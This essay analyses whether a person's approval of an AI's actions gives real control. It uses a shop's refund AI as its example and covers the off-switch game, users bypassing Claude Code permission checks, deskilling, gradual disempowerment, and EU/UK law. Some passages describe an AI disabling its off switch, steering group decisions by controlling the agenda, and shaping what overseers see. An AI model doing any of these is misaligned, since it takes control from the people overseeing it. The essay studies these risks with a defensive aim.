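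They also discuss a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car already has the right goal, which is to drive safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Most people would agree, but the same reasoning applies, uncomfortably, to a manager who clicks through fifty refunds without looking.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's skill. When good and bad actions matter equally, asking beats acting if

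(chance the action is bad × catch rate) > (chance it is good × mistaken-refusal rate)

At 60% confidence, a person who catches 13.6% of bad actions is worth asking as long as she refuses fewer than about 9% of good ones. The right confidence for the shop's AI would be 99%, since 990 of its 1,000 proposals are harmless. If the robot is that confident, acting alone yields 9.8 and asking a perfect judge yields 9.9, so asking can add at most 0.1. The careful manager, who catches 80% of harmful proposals, is then worth asking only if she refuses fewer than about 0.8% of the good ones, and she refuses 0.5%. If she caught only 13.6% of harmful proposals, she would be worth asking only if she refused at most one of the month's 990 good ones.

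The result changes if the robot expects the action to be bad. If the action has a 40% chance of being worth +10 and a 60% chance of being worth −10, acting yields −2 on average, so the robot would rather do nothing. Asking a person with perfect judgment would yield 4 on average. But if she approves all good actions and rejects only 13.6% of bad ones, asking yields about −1.2. A robot that cared about her interests would then drop the idea without asking her, because she would probably say yes even if the action were bad.

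A machine of this kind has a reason to keep asking only while it is unsure and the answers are informative. When a manager approves out of habit, the answers carry little information, and if the machine treats them as careful, it also becomes more confident than it should. If the machine is 60% sure that an action is good, one approval from a perfect judge means it could be certain, but one from somebody who misses 86.4% of bad actions should make it only about 63% sure.

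An overconfident AI is hard to correct, but a designer can't solve this by making the AI doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and that the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that the robot has the same goal as the person. Refund software trained to get high customer ratings might earn higher ratings if it never consulted a strict manager, however good her judgment.

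When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, they also model it simply. The person's chance of approving an action rises smoothly with its value, and she errs most often when little is at stake. Under their formula, she approves a harmful action less than half the time, so it can't describe Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have, and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic. The table above depends only on this more general result.

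The two players may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies what happens when they see only part of the situation. Suppose the warehouse log confirms that a customer returned a kettle, but the manager's screen doesn't show the log. The manager sensibly refuses the refund because she sees no proof. An AI that has read the log correctly would serve her better by paying without asking, but an AI that has misread the log would also conclude that it should pay without asking. Showing her the log might solve this problem, but an AI often works with far more information than anyone could put on a screen.

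The original game is also played only once, and the robot can learn what the person wants only from her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself whether to act. Over many rounds, a refusal could be worth more because it would also improve later proposals.

The game also assumes that asking is free. In an earlier example, ten minutes of a clerk's time cost the shop £3, so the manager's 1,000 minutes of checking would cost about £300 at the same wage. If each harmful refund is worth £40, stopping eight of them saves £320. Her month of careful checking therefore gains the shop £20, which doesn't account for the five customers she wrongly refused. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the same £300 of checking would save only about £54.

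Current software mostly asks for approval because a developer wrote a confirmation step, not because it decides to ask in the way described above. It would keep asking a manager who never read anything. It is usually people who weigh whether asking is worthwhile, and many decide that it isn't.

### Turning the questions off

By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on Bash, the tool the agent uses to run commands on a computer.

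Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had also created at least one standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Some 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so a user may think she has allowed one kind of action when she has let the agent do nearly anything without asking. The manager would do something similar if she clicked "don't ask again about damaged items" and left the AI to decide which items count as damaged.

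A click like this lasts, unlike an ordinary careless approval. Suppose someone has a 1 in 200 chance of clicking "don't ask again" at each prompt. After 200 prompts, the chance that she has clicked it is about 63%. The refunds manager sees 200 proposals in four days, so she could resist the option on all but one of them and still lose her veto within the week.

Some of the 62% of users who bypassed the checks at least once may still have had control. The figure would include someone who did so only once, on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it. Heavy users account for more of the sessions, and they may know what they are doing. Standing permissions can also be sensible policies of the kind Bratman describes, as long as the person remembers them and would still agree to them.

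Anthropic's solution was to send most of the questions to an automated check, which is now Claude Code's default. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. The check restores some protection because it suspends the broadest standing permissions while it is on. If the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. So the user gets few of the easy questions and some of the strangest ones, and may not have been following the work when they arrive.

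### More than anyone can read

Even people who leave the questions on may not have time to answer them properly. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what its agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and the whole week if that output doubled.

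That estimate covers only reading. A refund file takes a few seconds to read but much longer to check against the order, the photograph and the customer's earlier claims. Confirmations already take the shop's manager nearly 17 hours a month. If the shop grew to 10,000 requests a month, confirming them at one minute each would take 167 hours. That is more than a full-time job, and even a conscientious manager couldn't do it.

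By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic ran for six hours for every hour worked by the employees using them. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of every agent and every helper agent it started. Six agent hours are therefore not equivalent to six hours of human work, and the ratio doesn't measure how much there is to check. Anthropic is also unusual because it makes the agents and has built its work around them.

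Nobody has to read everything, just as a department head doesn't read every email her staff send. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees have turned to "meta-work", which includes building tools to make the agents' activity visible. Such tools could give people more control than reading would, but they also add a layer between the person and the action, and if an AI writes the summaries on a dashboard, it decides what the person notices.

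Diario TI adds that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for new instructions. This could mean that people still set the pace. But whoever pays for the agents can also see this idle time, and the quickest way to reduce it is to ask people fewer questions or have them answer faster.

### Skills that fade

Operators can also lose the skill they need to take over from a machine, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operator no longer gets practice running the plant, but taking over requires more skill than normal running because something unusual has happened.

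Bainbridge added that fading attention is not the only problem with using people as monitors. If the computer uses more information than the operator and decides faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time, and the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable.

Vallor argued that people who never make decisions don't learn to judge them. Bainbridge's point is more worrying for the shop because it applies to experts too. The manager decided refunds for years, so her first months with the AI may go well, but the shop is then relying on skill it no longer maintains. If the AI becomes so reliable that she rarely needs to step in, she will need more training to be ready when she does, while the owner will see less reason to pay for it.

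Evidence from medicine suggests, though not conclusively, that people can lose skills when they use AI regularly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that began using AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% during the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

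The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Critics, among them Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload. The researchers counted 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, and tired doctors miss things. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took decades to build.

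In the study's later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before AI was introduced. Trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so something besides the doctors' unaided skill had probably changed, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients. The fall in detection may still be partly a loss of skill, or of attention if doctors had begun to rely on the computer to spot adenomas. Estimating how much would require randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI and following them for longer.

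Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, and some feared losing the skills they need to write and criticise code. They would need the same skills to catch an AI agent's mistakes, and someone who has lost them may not notice the loss. Their fear doesn't show that their skills have declined, since people misjudge their own abilities.

### From one shop to a whole society

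If a shop's manager can no longer stop its AI, the owner can replace her, customers can go elsewhere, and a court can order the shop to pay. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these outside checks could also weaken.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A shop owner who wants to cheat customers needs clerks who will go along with it, and one of them may object or talk to a journalist. If AI can do the work, the owner no longer needs the clerks' consent.

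People could lose the power to stop AI even if no AI tries to take it. Each firm replaces people because AI is cheaper, and a firm that holds back loses business to its rivals. A government that relies less on workers' taxes has less reason to listen to workers. Companies can also spend their wealth on political influence, which makes it harder for politics to correct the economy, and both companies and governments can shape what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose the ability to change course without any single decision that looked like giving up control.

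People could lose the power to stop AI even if AI systems reliably served their users. Many people find this too pessimistic, because each person could ask her AI to warn her about such a trend and help her resist it. That would help a great deal, but it might not be enough. Every passenger who chose to drive to Ithaca got the journey they wanted, and the town still lost its railway. Similarly, an assistant that served one person perfectly might tell her that holding back alone would only cost her money.

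Others point out that people can keep influence without working. Pensioners vote, and shareholders can dismiss a company's directors. But votes and property depend on courts and officials to uphold them, and those institutions might also come to rely less on people. Oil-rich states offer mixed evidence. Some governments that live on oil revenue pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its people's labour, at least when people still run those institutions.

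The argument gives reasons to expect a trend but doesn't measure it. Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, researchers at RAND, have tried to build a model that could track it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that they started from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. They look at "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a question if they agree, and ask how the numbers of people and AIs in them change as AI takes on a larger role.

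In this model, people can lose influence because someone automates them out of a decision, or because AIs in effect become members of the group. As an example of the second, suppose a committee of five people decides by majority, and two of them give their seats to AIs that always vote together. The three remaining people still have a majority, but they must all vote against the AIs to defeat them. If the three vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, the AIs get their way seven times out of eight.

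Boudreaux calls the third mechanism agenda control and considers it the most subtle, because the AI has no vote and only influences which options people see. Choosing the order of votes can be enough. Suppose three partners own the shop and must pick a standard remedy for damaged goods:

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refund | Replacement | Voucher |
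| Ben | Replacement | Voucher | Refund |
| Cat | Voucher | Refund | Replacement |

Suppose two of three partners prefer a refund to a replacement, two prefer a replacement to a voucher, and two prefer a voucher to a refund. If an AI schedules the votes in pairs, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining option, the option left for last always wins. The AI therefore chooses the policy by setting the order of the votes, even though all three partners vote freely.

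According to RAND, people might not be able to regain control once they lose it. AIs in control would have to decide to hand power back, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly. The first obstacle is speculative because it assumes that AIs already hold power. The other two are familiar on a small scale, as in a shop whose last experienced refunds clerk left three years ago.

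The trend is harder to measure than to model. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is as hard to interpret as the manager's approval rate, but the other two measures are more informative.

RAND's threshold for people losing charge of a decision, the point where AI has shaped all the options, is also doubtful. Civil servants shape nearly every option a minister sees, yet ministers are sometimes still in charge of their departments. Boudreaux himself feels that AI has increased his agency in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to make.

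## When does the law treat a confirmed decision as a human one, and who answers for it?

A minister answers to parliament for the decisions her civil servants prepare, even if she signs them unread. But under European data protection law, if someone confirms an AI's decision without really considering it, the decision may still count as automated. The organisation that uses the AI then has extra duties to the person affected.

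### What "solely" means

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

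Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the EU's data protection regulators hold that a token human gesture doesn't exempt a decision. Otherwise, a company could avoid the article by paying someone to click yes. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's answer without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

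In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

It's less clear that Article 22 covers a £40 refund. The regulators' examples of significant decisions include refusing someone credit, a job or a state benefit. A customer with a cracked kettle may have a legal right to a refund, so wrongly refusing her arguably has a legal effect. But she keeps that right and can still enforce it. Article 22 would more clearly apply if the AI also reported suspected fraudsters to a database that other companies consult.

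Article 22 also protects the customer rather than the shop. When the manager approves a payment to a fraudster, the shop loses money, but nobody has been denied a human decision they wanted. The article matters when the AI proposes to reject a customer's valid claim, which is also where the manager's veto is weakest. If the manager refuses to confirm the rejection, the customer doesn't automatically get a refund. The customer gets the fallback outcome, which might be another attempt by the same AI. A manager who can only say no may therefore lack what the regulators mean by authority to change the decision.

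### When a score is already the decision

Sometimes the person with the final say works for a different organisation from the one whose software produced the answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete any she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court. The German court asked the CJEU whether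 producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and no one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To show that the score had a significant effect, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores.

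The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's answer had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't have done so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ would have had a right to an explanation, but nobody would have had to give her a useful one. The ruling instead puts the duties on the company that made the score. It also confirms that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains.

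According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, a credit score was less clearly a decision than a refusal of credit was, and the CJEU settled the point by relying on the German court's account of how lenders behave. So the ruling doesn't make every score a decision. If a bank's staff read the files and often lent to people with low scores, a score sent to that bank might not be a decision. Awkwardly, SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend partly on how carefully its clients' staff do their jobs.

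"Almost all cases" is also a kind of approval rate and has the same weakness as the refunds manager's, which is why the German court's finding that lenders relied heavily on the scores matters. A regulator examining the manager would also need evidence beyond her 99% approval rate.

The ruling applies less directly to the shop. SCHUFA used people's data for its own business, whereas a refund software company usually processes customers' data on the shop's instructions. The shop is then the controller under the GDPR and can't escape its duties by blaming its supplier. The GDPR also requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so if a customer challenges a decision, the shop should have to show that the manager's review was real.

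### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. So the EU regulators' interpretation of "solely" has in effect become the UK's legal definition. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

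The consequences are milder in the UK. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. Otherwise, organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about them and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. A UK shop whose manager approves every decision without reading it could therefore admit that its decisions are automated and offer these safeguards, which would probably help a wrongly rejected customer more than the manager's approval does.

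The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what makes human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM) meaningful. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. She must review every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

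The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity" for a human to "accept, reject or influence the decision", so even an unused veto is enough to keep a decision out of that category. The table applies both tests to the shop, assuming its decisions are significant enough to be covered.

| What happens in the shop | ICO's draft criteria | Test for the intelligence services |
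|---|---|---|
| The manager reads every file and can change the result | Human | Human |
| She approves all 1,000 proposals unread | Automated | Human |
| She reads 100 files and approves the other 900 unread | 100 human, 900 automated | Human |
| Decisions take effect after an hour unless she objects, and she never looks | Automated | Human |
| Decisions take effect at once, and she reviews complaints | Automated | Probably automated |

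A decision can also count as human when a computer applies a person's rule and nobody confirms the result. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to accept and has a computer apply the rule. The business made the decision, because the computer doesn't evaluate anyone. The shop owner's rule about refunding unopened parcels under £20 looks similar. So the law may treat refunds that nobody checks as the owner's decisions, but treat refunds that the manager confirms one by one as automated.

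I think this is the right result for a customer who wants someone to consider her case, but the test is a poor measure of how many mistakes the shop makes. Under the ICO's criteria, a manager who improves the AI's instructions and reads only a sample of cases makes fewer decisions that count as human, even if she prevents more bad refunds.

These criteria could still change. In August 2026 the guidance was not yet final, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). It will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, as the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains, and courts will have to take that code into account. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could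 give businesses certainty, but a future minister could also use them to declare that a quick click is enough. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations already implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### What the AI Act adds

Data protection law mostly decides after the fact whether a person was really involved. The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself. Its current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

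The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They need a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state", which matters if it has cancelled one order and not yet placed the next. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

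Article 14 also names automation bias, but the company's duty there is only to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the AI. A warning on the screen might satisfy that duty, and the end-of-life care experiment suggests that people can know about an influence and still follow it. Article 15 requires the company to declare how accurate its AI is, but neither article requires anyone to measure how many of the AI's mistakes the overseer catches.

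The strictest requirement applies to AI that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two reviewers each caught wrong matches at that rate, and their misses were independent, together they would catch about 25%. If each caught 80%, together they would catch 96%. The true figures would probably be lower, because both reviewers see the same misleading image and each may rely on the other.

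The organisation that uses the system must also ensure that its overseers have the competence, training, authority and support they need, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide. This matters because the company that sells the software can't stop a customer from assigning oversight to someone with fifty other files to check.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law, published in the Official Journal of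 the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

An ordinary refund assistant probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to the shop even then. A more general duty would apply if the shop were in the EU, but the Omnibus has weakened it. The AI Act used to require businesses to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, and now requires them only to take measures to support that understanding.

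### Do these rules make bad systems look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when the algorithm fails.

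The UK's Department for Work and Pensions cites human involvement as a key safeguard when it uses automation to detect benefit fraud. This is a fair defence if its staff investigate well, but if they mostly follow the computer, their involvement reassures the public without protecting claimants.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that Article 14 relies on oversight without evidence that it works. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, also doubts that people can properly oversee machines that exceed their own intellectual abilities, but it values the requirement as a commitment to human autonomy and to keeping people in charge.

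A commitment in principle won't help a claimant whose file nobody read, so a more practical reply to Green is that without such rules there would be no duty to enforce. The Uber drivers could challenge a symbolic review because under Article 22 it mattered whether the review was real. Without that test, Uber wouldn't have needed to involve any staff.

Green wants to replace the rules with a requirement that an agency justify using an algorithm in the first place, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and put both to public review. His objection is strongest against regulators who accept a training certificate and a stop button as proof that oversight works. Under the GDPR, a regulator could already ask a company to demonstrate that its reviewers change wrong decisions. I think the rules are worth having if regulators do this, but where they don't, Green is probably right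 that the rules mainly protect the organisation.

### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over it. In her analogy, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

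One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the operators' panel suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made the accident worse by reducing the emergency water supply, and early accounts emphasised their mistakes. A green tick beside "photo" could mislead the refunds manager in the same way as that light if it means only that the customer attached one.

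A later case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over but had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators gave her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

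Vasquez was partly to blame, since anyone in her seat should have known to watch the road. But Uber had designed a job in which a lapse of attention was likely and could be fatal, and only she was convicted. The operator closest to an accident can look like the only one at fault, even when others share the blame.

### When nobody seems to answer

Other philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and users of a learning machine can't fully predict or control what it does, so it may be unfair to hold them responsible, and the machine can't be held responsible either. In the shop, the software company never chose the bad refund, the owner never saw it, and the manager couldn't have spotted it.

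The gap seems smaller if we ask what each of them could have foreseen. Nobody knew which ten proposals would be harmful, but the owner could easily have known that some would be. She can answer for accepting that risk, much as the owner of a delivery firm can answer for running vans that will occasionally have accidents.

A company may have to pay for damage even if no one is morally at fault. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When a Canadian tribunal heard his case in 2024, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to compensate him. A customer wrongly denied a refund would likewise have a claim against the shop, whoever had approved the decision.

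### One harmful refund in a thousand

Suppose the manager approves 1,000 proposals, including one harmful refund. The other 999 approvals don't dilute her blame for that refund, just as a surgeon who operates on the wrong knee isn't excused by having operated correctly on other patients. But giving the final approval doesn't by itself make her solely to blame.

| How the refund got through | The manager's blame | Who else may be to blame |
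|---|---|---|
| The screen showed £400 for a £40 kettle, and she didn't look | Substantial | The software company, for the error |
| Finding the problem took five minutes, and she had one | Little, if the owner knew | The owner, for the workload |
| The photograph was a fake that nobody could have spotted on her screen | None | The fraudster, and anyone who knew the AI couldn't detect fakes and kept quiet |
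| She saw the problem but approved to protect her bonus | Heavy | The owner, for the bonus |

These amounts of blame don't have to add up to 100%. A court that divides damages must make the shares add up, but when two people push a stranger into a river, neither is less guilty because the other helped. The owner can be seriously to blame for an impossible workload without that reducing the manager's blame for ignoring a £400 kettle.

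A single harmful refund is also poor evidence that she was careless. The careful manager catches 80% of harmful proposals, so with ten of these a month, she will miss at least one in about 89% of months (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An owner who disciplined her after every miss would be punishing a careful manager nearly every month.

Her workload limits how many harmful refunds she could have stopped, even with more care. Suppose she can properly assess only 300 of the 1,000 proposals and cannot tell which ones need it most. If she catches 80% of the harmful proposals among those 300, her chance of stopping any particular harmful refund is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. About three in four would have gone out even if she had done her best.

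I would put most of the blame for a typical harmful refund in that shop on the owner, who set the workload, chose the software and keeps the savings. That changes if the manager hid the problem by confirming the other 700 as if she had reviewed them, because she led the owner to believe that a check existed. If she told the owner, who told her to keep clicking, the owner knew there was no check. The log would show her name beside the payment in both cases, so she would be wise to put the warning in writing.

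## Which arrangements keep the power to refuse a real one?

A written warning may protect the manager from blame, but it won't stop a harmful refund. The shop's owner could do more by changing which questions the software shows the manager, when it shows them, and what happens after the manager answers. Each change has a drawback, and there is little evidence for some of them.

### Asking less often

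Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had answered 50 prompts, so one remedy is to ask people to approve larger pieces of work. The manager could approve a single plan for thirty refunds for dented pans from one supplier, instead of confirming each refund. She would also see the total cost, which she can't see from a single refund.

People reject plans far more often than single commands, but they may still miss mistakes in the plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans for writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Some participants first had to answer questions about what the plan assumed, and others had to consider what would happen if an important step changed.

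People who examined the assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically reliable only in comparison with the what-if group, not with people who answered no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than people who answered no questions. So it isn't clear that such questions help people review plans.

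A plan also commits the manager to cases she hasn't seen. If one of the thirty customers cut her hand on a dented pan, the plan would cover that claim too, unless it sent injury claims back to the manager.

### Sorting by harm

The owner could keep single confirmations only where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests letting agents read information freely, having one reviewer approve minor changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS recommends sorting actions by fixed rules, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead an AI model that does the sorting. A fraudster might write "routine claim, no review needed" in a letter to the shop, but this wouldn't affect a rule based on the amount and the customer's history.

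Even when most of the proposals people see are bad, they may approve nearly half of the bad ones. In Yan's experiment, one group confirmed only the actions that an AI model had picked out beforehand. The model picked 10 of the 18 actions, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. People in this group blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who confirmed every action. However, the sessions were too short for much fatigue to build up, so the experiment couldn't show the main benefit of asking less often.

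Another group wrote their own standing rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, choosing whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or must never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the request, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that confirmed everything, perhaps because having written rules made them feel protected. In all, this group blocked only about 40% of such actions. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

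The "never" rules blocked 31 actions without needing anyone's attention at the time. A manager who knows she never wants to pay twice on the same photograph should therefore write that as a ban, because an instruction to ask her first works only if she is alert when the question comes.

Yan also tested an AI model that sorts software tools by what they can do, and simulated a "never" rule for each category. Because of sorting errors, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed.

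### Undoing instead of confirming

If the shop can reverse a refund, the manager doesn't have to spot the problem before saying yes. The shop could hold small refunds for two days, or issue them as store credit that it can cancel. Anthropic applies the same idea in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent edit files inside a project without asking because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes.

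A system can also try out some actions before a person approves them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a coding agent's command in a sealed-off copy of the computer, reports what changed, and discards the changes if the approver says no. In one test, a user asked the agent to publish a project with a particular tool. The tool published it but also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In another, a command meant to update a database also deleted three of its tables. Auto mode, tested with a substitute for Anthropic's own classifier, let both commands through because each was exactly what the user had requested. The report of changes showed the damage without anyone having to work out what the tool would do.

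These reports were typically under a kilobyte, compared with about 62 kilobytes for the full record, and barely slowed approval. But the approver was an AI model, so the timings don't show that people would read the reports.

Nobody can rehearse a bank transfer to a fraudster in this way. Reversal also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and a manager who knows she can cancel a payment tomorrow may check it less carefully today. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* suggests putting limits around the agent, such as a budget cap, so that even an undetected fault can do only limited harm. A cap of £5,000 a month on automatic refunds would limit the shop's losses, though honest customers would have to wait once the cap was reached.

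### Somewhere for a refusal to go

A manager who can change the amount doesn't have to choose between an excessive refund and a £10 voucher. AWS offers developers two arrangements. In the first, the user sees the proposed action and approves or rejects it. The second sends the action to the developer's own application, which can let someone change the details before it runs. This takes more work to build, and each correction takes the manager longer than clicking yes or no.

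AWS also advises developers to decide what happens if nobody answers, and says that the safe choice is typically to block the action. Blocking suits deletions and payments to strangers, but it harms a customer who is owed a refund for a broken kettle. For refunds, the shop needs a different fallback, such as sending the claim to a clerk after two days.

Most of the analysts in the coin-flip trial heard only one side. Showing the manager two remedies, each with its best reason, would address that problem, though it would take her more time to read. The AI would still choose which two remedies she sees, so she also needs to be able to enter a third.

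### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Seeing a proposal first can influence the view a manager forms. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs online with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four.

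Some participants saw the AI's answer and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or saw it only if they asked. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

| | All questions | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
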